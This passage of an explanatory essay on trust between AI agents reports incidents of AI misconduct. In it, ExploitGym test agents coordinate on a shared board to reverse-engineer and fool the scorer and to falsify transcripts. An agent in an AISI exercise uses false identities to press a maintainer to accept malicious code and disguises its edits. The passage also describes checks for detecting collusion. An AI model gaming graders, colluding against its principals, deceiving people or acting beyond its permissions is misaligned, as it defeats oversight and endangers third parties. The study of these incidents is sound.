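The gap for products is very large, but the human comparison is weak because it relies on only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item. The models are also old. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, questioned whether the models were recognising AI authorship, since the experiment didn't tell them who the author was. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that experts had typically written the product descriptions and abstracts, which makes poor human writing a less likely explanation.

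It also matters whether each model favours its own writing or all of them share a taste. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated these possibilities by fitting the results to

*y<sub>ij</sub>* = μ + *a<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>* + γ[*i* = *j*] + *e<sub>ij</sub>*.

Here *y<sub>ij</sub>* is how often model *j* chose the text by model *i* over the human one, and μ is a baseline. *a<sub>i</sub>* measures how strongly the models as a group favor model *i*'s writing, *b<sub>j</sub>* measures how strongly model *j* favors model-written text in general, and *e<sub>ij</sub>* is random error. The bonus γ applies only when a model judges its own writing.

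For products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' texts 77.5%, a bonus of 1.3 percentage points. Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of matching the models to the sets of choices, and 29 gave a bonus at least this large, so it could easily be due to chance. Across all three kinds of item, the bonus was 1.9 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a bonus of 5 points, but could have missed one of 2. This is a single-author preprint, but it reproduces the original results from the published data and supports the main finding. In product choices, every model picked GPT-4's text over the human one between 77% and 95% of the time.

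Because these models share a preference, a cheat can write one polished description that should appeal to purchasing agents built on any of them. The same preference puts an honest freelance translator who writes her own description at a disadvantage with all of these agents. To compete, she would have to pay for access to a good model, a cost Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". If everyone pays it, the descriptions all sound alike and don't help a purchasing agent judge anyone's Korean.

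Any signal that insiders share can exclude trustworthy outsiders like this, even when customers interpret it correctly. In a market of 100 translation agents with the original figures, 6 trustworthy agents and 28 untrustworthy ones lack the signal. A customer is right to turn down all 34, because each has only a 0.18 chance of being trustworthy. But the 6 trustworthy agents then never get the jobs that would give them a record.

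A purchasing agent can test itself for favoritism by rewriting an offer in a different style and seeing whether its choice changes. It can also compare offers using only a fixed set of fields, such as price, deadline and verified credentials. This removes the advantage of polished writing but not that of a well-known credential. Holding the fee until somebody has checked the work would make trying an outsider less risky.

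### Cooperation that no principal wanted

In the failures described so far, an agent relies on the wrong counterpart. Reliance can also go wrong when agents judge each other correctly and keep their promises, but work together on something their principals would have forbidden. For example, the purchasing agent and the translation agent could agree to mark every job "approved" without checking it, because both principals reward finished jobs.

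A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

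OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit known weaknesses in software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some agents looking for a way to cheat noticed traces of others in a shared system and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

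The agents used many of the methods that help strangers cooperate honestly. They gave themselves names, split up the work and developed shared rules with labels such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP". One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Some agents had little budget left, and recruiters persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but would inform the others. One recruiter ended its appeal with "please honor commit". These agents might have scored well on a test of whether agents keep their commitments.

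Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each answer. They had concluded this from a paper about ExploitGym, and established members passed it on to newcomers, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Many agents therefore worked on falsifying their transcripts even though, as far as METR could tell, the answers they already had would have passed. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale, but it may have missed more sophisticated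 ones.

The case shows that agents can organise themselves against their principal's wishes on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar agents from different developers. OpenAI ran all of these agents, they were taking the same test, and Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from one internal model, so the agents were largely dealing with copies of themselves. How much the cooperation helped them is also unclear, because they sometimes came into conflict and had found no general way to fool the scorer by the end of the period METR studied. METR stands by its conclusions, but it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it says are often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report.

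A principal can look for messages that have nothing to do with the job, or for assignments from an agent that nobody put in charge. A lack of disputes can be a warning too. Suppose a translation firm's customers normally reject 5% of its work, but one purchasing agent has approved 200 jobs in a row. At the normal rejection rate, the chance of that is about 1 in 28,000. The principal should then have somebody else check a few of the translations. It should also keep records where the agents can't change them, because agents that break the rules together can also help each other hide it.

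### False identities

A person can also be the target. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

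The false identities were Sybil identities, meaning that one party controlled them all, so their endorsements together amounted to one at most, and to none if the accounts were free to create. A maintainer who examines the code doesn't need to know how many real people are asking.

The agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. An account's history was then no longer evidence about who was using it, as happens when an identity is sold.

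AISI found no resulting harm and warns against generalising from so few events. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. An error also made some tasks look impossible to complete by permitted means, but agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had what they needed to finish the task properly. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. It plans tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checks that every task has a permitted solution.

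### Whether weak signals are better than none

The argument for using signals that are easy to fake or misread is that agents need some way to start dealing with strangers. A purchasing agent that waited for proof of honesty would never send its first message, and even a slightly informative signal helps it decide whom to approach. The argument against is that a weak signal can replace a better check, leaving customers less careful than they would have been without the signal.

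In the padlock survey, everyone saw the same legitimate online shop. With a padlock in the address bar, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% when there was no icon. An honest shop would therefore have lost about a third of its willing customers without the padlock. But the padlock didn't show whether the shop was honest, so a dishonest shop with the same page could have gained just as much from it. These were answers to a hypothetical question, and von Zezschwitz and colleagues caution that people may think about the padlock more in a survey than when they shop.

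Which side is right depends on whether the customer still checks. Suppose the purchasing agent in the urgent deal can have someone examine a sample translation. This check costs 0.2, catches 80% of cheats before payment and never rejects an honest agent. As before, a good translation is worth 2 and a bad one loses 6. The table gives the average value of each approach.

| Approach | If 30% of untrustworthy agents send the signal | If 45% do |
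|---|---|---|
| Ignore the signal and check an agent chosen at random | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Pay an agent that sends the signal, without checking | 0.55 | 0 |
| Check an agent that sends the signal | 1.22 | 1.00 |

A purchasing agent that relies on the signal instead of checking gains almost nothing at first and is clearly worse off once imitation spreads. The signal remains valuable if the agent uses it to choose whom to check, even when the signal alone no longer justifies payment. On these figures, the critics are right about how people and agents may use weak signals, but that isn't a reason to get rid of the signals. The exception is a signal that cheats send more often than honest agents do, such as TRUSTe's seal, because customers who use it to choose whom to check start with a worse group.

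Google could change the icon in Chrome, but it couldn't make users examine a shop before buying from it. The company that runs the purchasing agent has more control over it, because it can set up the payment program to hold the money until the result of the sample check arrives.
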